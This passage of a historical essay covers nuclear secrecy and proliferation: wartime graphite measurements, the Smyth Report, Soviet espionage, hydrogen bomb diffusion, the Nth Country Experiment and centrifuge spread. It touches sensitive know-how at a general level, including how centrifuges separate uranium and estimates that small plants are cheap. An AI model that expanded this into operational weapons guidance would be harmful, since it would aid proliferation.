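where N is the number of atoms in a given volume and σₛ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Both sides took σₛ to be about 4 barns, when the right value is 4.9, so both overstated absorption by about a fifth. Bothe got 9.2 millibarns for his graphite. To find out how much of this came from impurities, he burned some and measured the ash, which accounted for only 1.7, and he attributed the rest to carbon. He did not know that boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, largely escapes when graphite burns. Fermi had done the same experiment two weeks earlier and had also lost more than half of his boron. The low American figure of 1940 was itself almost certainly a lucky error, and a repetition in 1942 gave 4.9.

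Park and colleagues' corrected figures show how much the samples differed.

| Material | Absorption measured in wartime (millibarns) | Corrected absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Standard American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer graphite, United States | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Purified American graphite (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
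| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

The best graphite Germany made in quantity was less pure than any that Fermi's team considered, and a reactor built from it would have been impractically large. American graphite was better mostly because it was made from an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. A trial pile built with this graphite in May 1942 reached k = 0.995, so one starting neutron would lead to a total of 1/(1 − k), or 200, before the reaction died out. The government then gave the work its highest priority, and the country's largest graphite producer raised its furnace temperature to 3,000°C to remove more of the impurities. Siemens had also used American petroleum coke until the imports stopped in January 1940.

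German scientists could suspect impurities without Fermi's number. Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns for pure carbon in 1939, and Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron in April 1941, a few months after Bothe's experiment. The German army mentioned the boron in its review of February 1942 but still rejected graphite, because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

Park and colleagues conclude that this was a rational decision for a country short of coke. They are convincing on the materials, but less so on what the Germans might have tried had they known in 1940 that graphite could work. A published figure would have given the Germans a reason to look for cleaner coke while the war was still going well for them. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's study of Szilard, takes a similar middle position. It concludes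 that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that the project was so far behind for other reasons that this may have made little difference. The largest of those reasons was money. Walker puts the two programmes roughly level until the summer of 1942, when the Americans began to invest in huge factories and the Germans did not.

The carbon figure probably stayed secret as well as it did because it was hard to measure. Fermi's experiment took about four tons of graphite, and Szilard found that no American customer had ever ordered that much of the pure grade. Few laboratories could easily have repeated the measurement, whereas any well-equipped one could look for neutrons from fission. According to Weart, British and Soviet scientists also neglected carbon at first.

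### What the silence gave away

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. Two years later Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia, a science news site, he got hold of recent foreign journals and found that they no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too.

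A specialist could easily see the gap. Turner had reviewed about a hundred papers on fission from the first year alone, and the best-known researchers in a crowded field had stopped publishing at the same time. To hide the gap, Breit's committee would have needed a steady supply of harmless papers from physicists who were by then busy with secret work. A country's whole profession cannot hope to stop publishing unnoticed, though a single company might if it stopped in only one narrow area.

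It is uncertain how much Flerov's letter achieved. The Wilson Center, a Washington institute that publishes Soviet archive documents, dates Stalin's first, small weapons programme to late 1942 and early 1943, and credits both his scientists and intelligence reports. Soviet spies in Britain had sent news of the bomb work there in 1941, so Moscow had better evidence than the absence of published articles. Other Soviet physicists had reached the idea from published papers. In February 1941, well before Flerov wrote, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) argued for military use of atomic energy and cited recent research, most of it from abroad.

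Flerov learned from the silence that a project existed, but nothing about how to carry one out. Breit's censorship therefore still protected the results it withheld, including the carbon figure. But it also drew attention to the subject, which is a real drawback if a rival has not yet decided whether to start its own project.

### Sorting the secrets, 1945–46

After Hiroshima, the American government had to decide which secrets to keep. On 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, with a foreword by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. The *Smyth Report* (Groves and Smyth, 1945) covered the project's administrative history and basic science but left out what Groves considered military secrets. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of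 Information*, the project's leading participants reviewed the text, the head of the British scientific group agreed to its release, and President Truman gave final approval.

It seems odd that Groves, who was obsessed with security, published Smyth's official account. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an online paper that draws on several histories of the period, gives three reasons. First, citizens of a democracy ought to know about so important a weapon. Second, the Soviet Union could probably get most of the information anyway. Third, journalists and tens of thousands of former employees were about to start talking, and an official account would show them what they could and could not disclose. Smyth could also leave out the sensitive parts, which leaks would have included.

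Groves still needed a rule for the thousands of wartime reports that scientists and contractors wanted to publish. In November he asked Richard Tolman, a Caltech scientist who advised him, to draft one. The Department of Energy's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* lists J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Harold Urey among the members of Tolman's committee. The committee first reported within about two weeks. It sorted the project's research and production topics into three classes, broadly those fit for release at once, those that might be released later and those that should stay secret. The members doubted that keeping scientific information secret could help national security for long, but they accepted that some classification would continue.

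Tolman's committee had tried to separate science from technique, but Congress restricted the whole subject in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created the legal category of Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. Such information was therefore "born secret", meaning secret from the moment it existed, even if a physicist with no access to government files had worked it out at home.

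The law had the same weakness seen in 1939, because it bound Americans but some of the relevant physicists lived elsewhere. Rosenthal and Stern, in a chapter excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, judge that the policy failed to stop the Soviet Union, which had already penetrated American secrecy and had scientists capable of using what it found. The policy also hindered a civilian industry. Baracca (2012), in *The Global Diffusion of Nuclear Technology*, notes that supporters of private nuclear power disliked the rules and that Congress changed them radically in the 1950s.

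### Outline or detail

Groves's critics in government thought he had guarded the wrong things. He was protecting the most advanced technical details, while they worried about the general outline: which methods the Americans had tried, how large the effort was and what had worked. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who concluded in a 2009 book that in the late 1940s the critics "were more right than wrong".

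An outline can be very valuable because it lets a rival skip the methods that fail. Suppose there are five plausible ways to make fissile material, only one works, and testing each takes a year. A state that tests them one after another will need three years on average, while a state that has read which one works will need only one. A rich country can test all five at once and lose no time, but it pays for five programmes. The United States did roughly this, backing several methods of enriching uranium as well as plutonium. The Soviet Union, with much of its industry in ruins, had more to gain from knowing which methods worked.

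Gordin's evidence for how the Soviets used the Smyth Report supports him. The report served as a general guide to enrichment methods, a checklist of problems and a textbook for the many thousands of engineers and workers drafted into the project. Stolen papers could not easily have replaced it as a textbook, because intelligence services show such material to very few people for fear of exposing their sources. Stalin also chose to copy the American path as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable.

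But the Soviet programme is a poor test of whether the outline or the details mattered more, because it had both. Spies, chiefly Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, delivered many of the details that Groves had cut from the report, and neither Groves nor his critics knew at the time how much the spies had passed on. The outline alone would have left Soviet engineers with years of work, but it may have helped them judge which details mattered.

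Even if Gordin is right that the outline was the more useful secret, Groves can still be defended because it was much harder to keep. Tens of thousands of people knew that the United States had built enormous plants in Tennessee and Washington state, and roughly what for, while only a few hundred knew the exact dimensions of a component. If Groves had suppressed the Smyth Report, the outline would probably have come out a year or so later anyway, and he would have lost control over what it contained.

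### Knowing that it can be done

Rosenthal and Stern say the greatest secret was that a nuclear weapon could be made, and the United States revealed it by bombing Hiroshima. Knowing that a weapon is possible makes it easier for a government to justify paying for one. A project that costs C and has a chance *p* of success is worth starting only if the result is worth more than C/*p*. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. At Fermi's early estimate of a 10 percent chance, a government would have to value the bomb at more than $20 billion to justify that spending. Once success is nearly certain, a value slightly above $2 billion is enough.

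Military officials in the United States and Germany expected little from fission research in 1939–42. In October 1939 an American army officer told Szilard and his friends that it was naive to expect a new explosive to contribute much to defence, and the government promised them $6,000. German army officials gave up the uranium project because they did not expect it to affect the war.

The news of Hiroshima also changed what scientists did. Ten German researchers heard it on the radio at Farm Hall, an English country house where the British were holding them and secretly recording their conversations. Until then they had believed their own work was ahead. Within about a week Heisenberg gave the others a largely correct account of how much uranium a bomb needs. Historians disagree about whether he first worked it out there or had understood it since early in the war.

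Soviet physicists were already convinced. In September 1944 Kurchatov, the scientific head of the project, wrote to Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's security chief, to plead for more support, although Soviet intelligence had been reporting on the Anglo-American work for three years. Stalin knew from leaked documents that the Americans believed in the bomb, but it took Hiroshima to persuade him to fund a Soviet one fully. Two weeks after the explosion, he put Beria in charge of a special committee with almost unlimited resources. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

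## How much time did secrecy about bomb designs buy?

The bomb that the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 was nearly a copy of the plutonium bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The test date therefore shows how long it took to build a bomb from a stolen design, not how long it would have taken to work out the design. To estimate how much time a secret design could buy, historians have to imagine a Soviet project without spies or look at cases in which physicists had to work out a design themselves.

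### What the spies delivered

Two physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bombs, each gave Moscow a description of the plutonium implosion design, so Moscow could check one account against the other. Klaus Fuchs, a German Communist, had fled the Nazis to Britain and joined the British atomic project, which sent him to America. Ted Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. He did not want the only country with the bomb to be able to blackmail the Soviet Union at the peace conference.

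The check was valuable because Beria, who controlled Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. In October 1941, John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, had passed on a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible within a few years. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that nobody acted on the report for most of a year, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Beria thought the report might be disinformation. Holloway says Kurchatov first saw it in late 1942 and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

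After the war, the physicist Yakov Terletsky joined the secret police's department for atomic espionage and found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, which excerpts Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. Most of the reports were American, and they covered reactors, nuclear measurements, enrichment plants and the first bomb test.

The most useful pages were probably those with data that Soviet physicists could not have calculated. They had no samples of plutonium, so the data on how it behaves were new to them. They needed less help with theory. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton had worked out that a uranium bomb would need kilograms of material rather than tons, using a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Cambridge the year before.

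Kurchatov wrote that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research" (quoted in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). He could not tell most of his colleagues where the guidelines came from. Many of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. He and Khariton, who ran the design laboratory, copied the American bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly. Kurchatov had first aimed for 1947, but the project had trouble making plutonium, had to shut its first production reactor for a year, and was still two years late.

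### One year, two years or none

Moscow had the design in 1945 and no bomb until 1949, so a missing design cannot have been what held the project up in between. A bomb needs a design, ready at date D, and fissile material, ready at date M. Leaving aside the time for assembly, the earliest possible test comes at

T = max(D, M)

With the spies, D was 1945 and M was 1949. If Soviet physicists could have finished their own design by 1949, and the stolen papers did not speed up the reactors, the theft saved no time. If their own design would have taken until 1951, the theft saved two years. If the papers on reactors and chemical plants brought the plutonium forward by a year, the theft saved at least a year, however good the designers were.

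The closest thing to evidence about D is the second Soviet test, in September 1951, of a bomb that Soviet physicists had designed themselves. It suggests a rough date of 1951. That could be too early, because the designers had learned a lot from building the copy, or too late, because they could have spent those years working on their own design instead.

Most published estimates put the time the Soviet Union saved by spying at one to two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave that figure for Fuchs in November 1950, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY* (1950). He gave no calculation, but said that about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb and that Fuchs "knew all about it". Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, gives a year or two for all Soviet espionage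 and cites Holloway. But Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which makes the saving two to three years. He bases this on the strength of Soviet physics, radiochemistry and engineering, and on the progress of Soviet chain-reaction research by 1941. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* reports a range of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. These are informed guesses, none based on a published year-by-year schedule for a project without spies.

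Gordin, in his 2009 book, doubts that the spies saved any time. He argues that Soviet scientists had to check the stolen data so laboriously that they might have done as well without it, although he accepts that it removed a great deal of uncertainty. His point about uncertainty is more convincing than his doubt about the time saved. Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, and without the spies, Soviet scientists would have had to make some plutonium before they could get data on it.

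The witnesses also had reputations to defend. According to History Today, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed in the 1990s that their information was behind the success of the Soviet bomb. This angered the scientists, who published the secret record to show what they had done themselves. They admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid approaches that would have failed, but said it had left them many problems to solve.

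### What the Americans expected

American forecasts offer a rough check on these estimates, because none explicitly allowed for the spies. Most of the forecasts below come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, an article about why the forecasters were wrong.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65 |
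| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | About 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Groves knew more secrets than anyone else on the list, but his forecast was the worst. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces the forecast to the American industrialists whom Groves consulted in May and June 1945. An official at DuPont, which had built an ammonia plant in Moscow, told him that Soviet mechanics had let the machinery "pound itself to death". DuPont's president thought the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant even if it already had the basic plans. In 1948 Groves told magazine readers that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb within ten years even with a complete set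 of American blueprints, and that part of the set would weigh more than 230 tons.

Gordin points out that a shortage of uranium and a ruined economy slowed the Soviet project most, as Groves had predicted. But Groves did not account for Stalin, who could force the whole economy to serve the bomb at the expense of a hungry population.

The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became less accurate as its analysts worked on them. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that they started with a range of 1950 to 1953 and gradually settled on the later end. They relied on old geological surveys of Soviet uranium and used the American project as a timetable, which left out what the Soviet Union had gained from spies, German scientists, published information and knowing for certain that a bomb would work. British intelligence also based its forecast on uranium but expected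 a bomb by January 1951. On 3 September 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test over the Pacific. The CIA still repeated its date of mid-1953 on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it.

Szilard, Bethe and Seitz all expected a Soviet bomb in about 1951, without allowing for spies. It came about two years earlier, which agrees fairly well with Holloway's estimate of how much time the spies saved. The match could easily be luck, since the forecasters also knew nothing of Stalin's priorities or the trouble with the reactors.

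### The hydrogen bomb

The central secret of the hydrogen bomb was a single idea that one physicist could explain to another in a conversation, whereas the plans for an atomic bomb and its factories filled many thousands of drawings. The hydrogen bomb is therefore a clearer test of whether a state can keep an idea to itself. American physicists led by Edward Teller had spent years on an approach called the Classical Super, which did not work. In the spring of 1951, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the staged, or Teller–Ulam, design, on which all modern hydrogen bombs depend. The United States tested it in November 1952, and four other countries have since demonstrated staged weapons beyond serious dispute.

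| Country | First atomic bomb test | First successful staged test | Years after the American staged test | Years after own first atomic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | – | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| China | October 1964 | December 1966 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 15.8 | 8.5 |

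(Some of these dates depend on what counts as success. Britain's first staged test, in May 1957, gave a disappointing yield. China's test of 1966 was a deliberately small trial of the principle, and the full-scale bomb followed in June 1967.)

Fuchs had told Moscow about the American work, but he last had contact with that work in 1946, when the Classical Super was still the main line of research. In 1948, Soviet leaders set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs. Zeldovich's group received the stolen material. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. Sakharov came up with the "layer cake", a less powerful type of hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. Zeldovich's work on the Classical Super led nowhere, which shows that spies can pass on a rival's mistakes as well as its discoveries.

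A public announcement had more effect on the timing. Soviet physicists recommended a hydrogen bomb programme in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing. In February 1950, as soon as newspapers reported that Truman had ordered an American hydrogen bomb, Beria asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them that month.

Soviet physicists reached the staged design in 1954, about three years after Teller and Ulam. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* treats it as suspicious that several of them thought of it at once, and people have suggested various leaks. A 1990 article, reissued by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), argues that fallout from the 1952 American test may have revealed the idea. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a document containing the secret (Physics Today, *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues*). A book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman alleges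 that there was an undiscovered spy at Los Alamos, but historians called the case sketchy when the book appeared (Physics Today, *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?*, 2008).

Soviet documents are evidence against this. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that after the 1952 test a memorandum to the new Soviet premier could say only that it had probably involved some thermonuclear reaction, and gave no yield. In November 1955, when the Soviet staged bomb was ready, its makers wrote to the leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, but thought it likely because American explosions were so large. If they had stolen the idea, they would not have needed to guess. The letter does suggest that they learned from the size of the 1954 American explosions in the Pacific that a much better design than the layer cake existed.

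Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, give another reason for the Soviets' speed. Soviet designers had been struggling to enlarge the layer cake, and what they learned probably helped them find the next idea. American physicists had dismissed the layer cake as a dead end. Fuchs may still have contributed a little. Teller believed some of Fuchs's work in 1946 had come close to the later design, while Bethe thought anything Fuchs could have passed on was useless or misleading. The argument was also political, because Teller had called for a hydrogen bomb early and others had opposed him.

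There is less evidence of theft in the other three countries, though France probably had some help. Britain had taken part in the wartime work, and its scientists could study fallout from American and Soviet tests, but the standard histories treat the British design as largely a rediscovery. The United States did not resume full cooperation until 1958, after Britain had succeeded. Chinese accounts credit Yu Min and his colleagues, who found the approach in the autumn of 1965, five years after the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers. In France, Michel Carayol proposed the right idea in the spring of 1967, but his colleagues did not recognise its importance. French participants later said that William Cook, who had led the British hydrogen bomb work, let a French official know that autumn which approach was correct. If so, the leak only helped the French choose among ideas they already had.

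The intervals for China and France in the table are long mostly because both countries built their first atomic bombs late. China needed only 2.2 years after its first atomic test. France took 8.5 years and is the best evidence that one missing idea can delay a country with good physicists, although the French put little effort into the problem until the mid-1960s.

### Three young physicists at Livermore

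In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a small country could design an atomic bomb from public sources. The "Nth country" was the unknown next country to get nuclear weapons. The laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics and had no experience with weapons. Pipkorn left early, and Robert Selden, another recent physics PhD, replaced him.

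The participants could read anything unclassified but had no access to secret work. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and weapons scientists at the laboratory told them what the result would have been. They chose an implosion design because they thought the simpler gun-type design was too easy to impress anyone. They finished in about two and a half years, with roughly three person-years of work. The laboratory has released only a heavily censored summary, but its experts apparently judged the design credible. The participants later said they had learned that their bomb would have exploded with a force similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

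This is strong evidence that secrecy about basic designs was worth little by the 1960s. It is much weaker evidence about 1945, because the team could draw on twenty years of open publications, including the Smyth Report, and knew from the start that such a bomb worked. The simulated experiments also gave them reliable answers without the months of failed trials that a real laboratory would have faced. And since nobody built the bomb, they never had to make plutonium, machine it or find out whether the parts fitted. The Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people in 1951, including miners in Eastern Europe, and very few of them worked on design.

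### The Progressive case

In the late 1970s Howard Morland, a freelance journalist whose only scientific training was a few college courses, set out to show that the design of the hydrogen bomb was no longer secret. He read encyclopedias and other public material, toured weapons factories and interviewed people who had worked in the industry. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish what he had pieced together.

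The government sued to stop it. It argued that, under the born-secret rule of the Atomic Energy Act, the article contained Restricted Data even if Morland had never seen a classified document. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication. He accepted that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the magazine's First Amendment rights, but he thought that wrongly allowing it could open the way to nuclear war. By suing, the government also revealed that Morland had got something right, since it would hardly have gone to court over a bad guess.

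A researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found reports with information similar to that in Morland's article on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. In August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected material on nuclear weapons, wrote his own account of the bomb's design in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September. The next day the government dropped its case because it no longer had a secret to protect, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

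The injunction had lasted about six months. By then, all five countries in the table had possessed the hydrogen bomb for over a decade, so it could only have kept the secret from other countries. Since publication, India has claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998 and North Korea in 2017, though outside experts dispute India's claim in particular. Most countries were evidently held back by something other than not knowing the idea.

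### What a few years were worth

So if a state had good physicists and was willing to pay, American secrecy about designs delayed its bomb by a few years, not decades. Even perfect secrecy might have delayed the first Soviet bomb by less than that. History Today suggests that a difference of six months to two years seems insignificant compared with a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades.

But those two years would have been 1949 to 1951. Burr writes that Stalin had turned down an earlier request from Kim Il-sung, but that the bomb emboldened him to support Kim's invasion of South Korea in June 1950. Stalin had other reasons to change his mind, such as the Communist victory in China, and the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs even at the end of 1951. Still, it is quite possible that he would have made Kim wait without the 1949 test. In Washington the test strengthened the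 case for a hydrogen bomb and for the huge increase in military spending that officials proposed in April 1950.

The value of a lead depends on how its holder uses it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the West was not inclined to use its years of monopoly for expansion or a preventive war. The hydrogen bomb made falling behind more dangerous. Holloway describes a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory which found that the roughly 1,000 atomic bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957, with perhaps 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, the United States could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. If the Soviet Union had reached the staged design as long after the United States as France did, it would have had no equivalent weapon during those years or for most of the 1960s.

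## Why have few states built nuclear weapons if the principles are public?

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa is the only country that built its own and then gave them up. Many more have good physicists and enough money to try. Perhaps fissile material is too hard to get, or the necessary skills are too hard to learn from documents, or most governments do not want a bomb. If material is the obstacle, guards and inspectors can stop a programme even when the design is public. But if most governments do not want a bomb, people are wrong to credit export controls for their restraint.

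### Fissile material

The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, where it made enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos cost about 4 percent. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes an estimate by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that wartime Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. More than sixty years later, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) still called making fissile material the hardest step towards a bomb.

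Groves tried to control uranium at its source. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust, a joint agency that bought uranium ore around the world. The richest ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, and the Trust soon had a contract for it. By the end of 1945, Groves estimated the Trust's share of world uranium production at about 97 percent. But that estimate counted only existing production, and hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war because there was little use for it.

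The plutonium route weakened the monopoly further. A uranium bomb uses only the 0.7 percent of natural uranium that enrichment separates out. A reactor can run on natural uranium and turn some of the other 99.3 percent into plutonium, so a rival needed only enough ore for one large reactor and a steady supply to refuel it. The first Soviet production reactor took about 150 tonnes of uranium. Soviet search teams had found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia soon supplied far more. A government that wants bombs can also mine ore that is too poor for a company to mine at a profit.

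Civilian reactors also make plutonium, so the spread of nuclear power gave more states a possible source of material for bombs. India took the plutonium for its 1974 test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will sell and on what conditions. Individual governments had refused sales long before then. According to Burr, Brazil tried to buy gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, from a West German firm in 1954. The American occupation authorities blocked the sale, although the machines would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

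Inspections are meant to catch what export controls miss. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian plants. Inspectors check records, seals and cameras. They focus on fissile material because, as Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or give off detectable emissions, whereas a state can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. The system's weakness became obvious in 1991, when Iraq was found to have been running a large secret programme at undeclared sites. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

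In the 2025 law article *Open-Source Nukes*, Muth takes the case for controlling material much further. He argues that the scarcity and careful custody of fissile material are the real safeguard, and that trying to hide the design of a decades-old device is futile. He wants governments to publish safe, tested designs for relatively low-yield fission bombs, so that states determined to have one would not need to experiment in secret, possibly near cities. His model is Volvo, which let every carmaker use its patented three-point seatbelt.

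The first half of this argument is much stronger than the second. A state can accept that custody of the material matters most and still keep designs classified, because a design is the last obstacle for anyone who steals the material. Publishing designs might not stop the experiments either, because a new nuclear power has a reason to test even a proven design, if only to show others that it works. Muth also assumes that uranium has not become meaningfully easier to enrich, but Kemp's research on centrifuges suggests that it has.

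### Can a state forget how to build a bomb?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that skill is a bigger obstacle than most people assumed, because much of what designers know exists only in the designers themselves. If they retire without training successors, nuclear weapons will in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". The textbooks would survive, but a state that wanted the bomb again would have to repeat something like the original process of discovery.

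MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes partly from history. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing a bomb would be too easy once the material was available. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The pair's newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, points out that the Soviet Union took slightly longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it, despite having Fuchs's description. Britain took longer still, although several of its scientists had worked on the original. Iraq bought a lot of good equipment and then needed time to learn how to run it.

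They also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who simulate explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. Between 10 and 30 percent of American nuclear tests served to check the programs, and designers were often happy if a result came within 25 percent of the prediction. Only a few dozen Americans were fully experienced designers, and the number was falling. It takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, according to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal.

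Dennis's best example is Livermore. When it opened in 1952, its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two bombs still failed, and one did not knock over the tower it stood on. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Livermore's staff were deliberately trying unfamiliar designs and materials, but it shows that documents were not enough.

The history of slow programmes is weaker evidence, because much of the delay came from making the fissile material. Britain got its first plutonium from the Windscale reactors in spring 1952 and tested a bomb that October. China made its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964 and tested a bomb that October. The Soviet Union tested within about three months of having enough plutonium. If design work had been the main obstacle, these countries would have had material in storage for years before testing. A lack of skill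 may still have caused some of the delay, because building and running a reactor or an enrichment plant takes a lot of skill.

Later builders also had advantages that the Soviet and British teams lacked. They could read decades of published physics, and an ordinary computer is now far more powerful than any that a weapons laboratory had in the 1960s. Even then, the Nth Country Experiment suggested that beginners could produce a credible design from public sources. The judgement that takes ten years to acquire matters most for compact, efficient warheads, and a state's first bomb need not be compact or efficient. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, as South Africa to some extent did.

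Tacit knowledge can also become less important over time. Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Now a laboratory can buy a machine to do it. Computer-controlled machine tools have similarly reduced the tacit knowledge needed for metalworking, which was one of the hard parts of building a bomb. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme, causes more early failures and raises its cost, but is unlikely to stop it.

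The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and its experience since then is a partial test of whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented. In Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, the official in charge of the American stockpile said that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus. But according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, supercomputers and underground experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion helped the laboratories recruit and train a new generation. The skills decay, but a rich state can keep them if it wants to. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of skill as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, since a state would also have to dismantle the institutions and material supplies and stop seeing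 the weapons as valuable.

### Centrifuges and choice

Kemp's study of gas centrifuges is the most direct challenge to the idea that technology holds states back. A centrifuge spins uranium in the form of a gas. The slightly heavier molecules move towards the wall, so the gas nearer the centre contains a little more of the uranium that a bomb needs. One machine separates the molecules only slightly, so a plant passes the gas through many machines in turn. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviet Union had captured in 1945, helped develop a simple, efficient centrifuge there. After his release he rebuilt it at the University of Virginia, largely from memory.

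American officials saw the danger early. A contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission judged that building a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult, in a declassified report written more than fifty years before the National Security Archive (2012) published it. By then the technology was spreading. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), a history blog post, attributes much of this to the enthusiasm for civilian nuclear energy that followed President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. It quotes Kemp's finding that at least twenty countries had built or acquired centrifuges.

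Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state can now make a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal staff and equipment, and that many or most developing countries could probably do the same today. Kemp, quoted by Milan, estimates that a plant able to make enough uranium for one bomb a year could cost as little as $20 million, and says it would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

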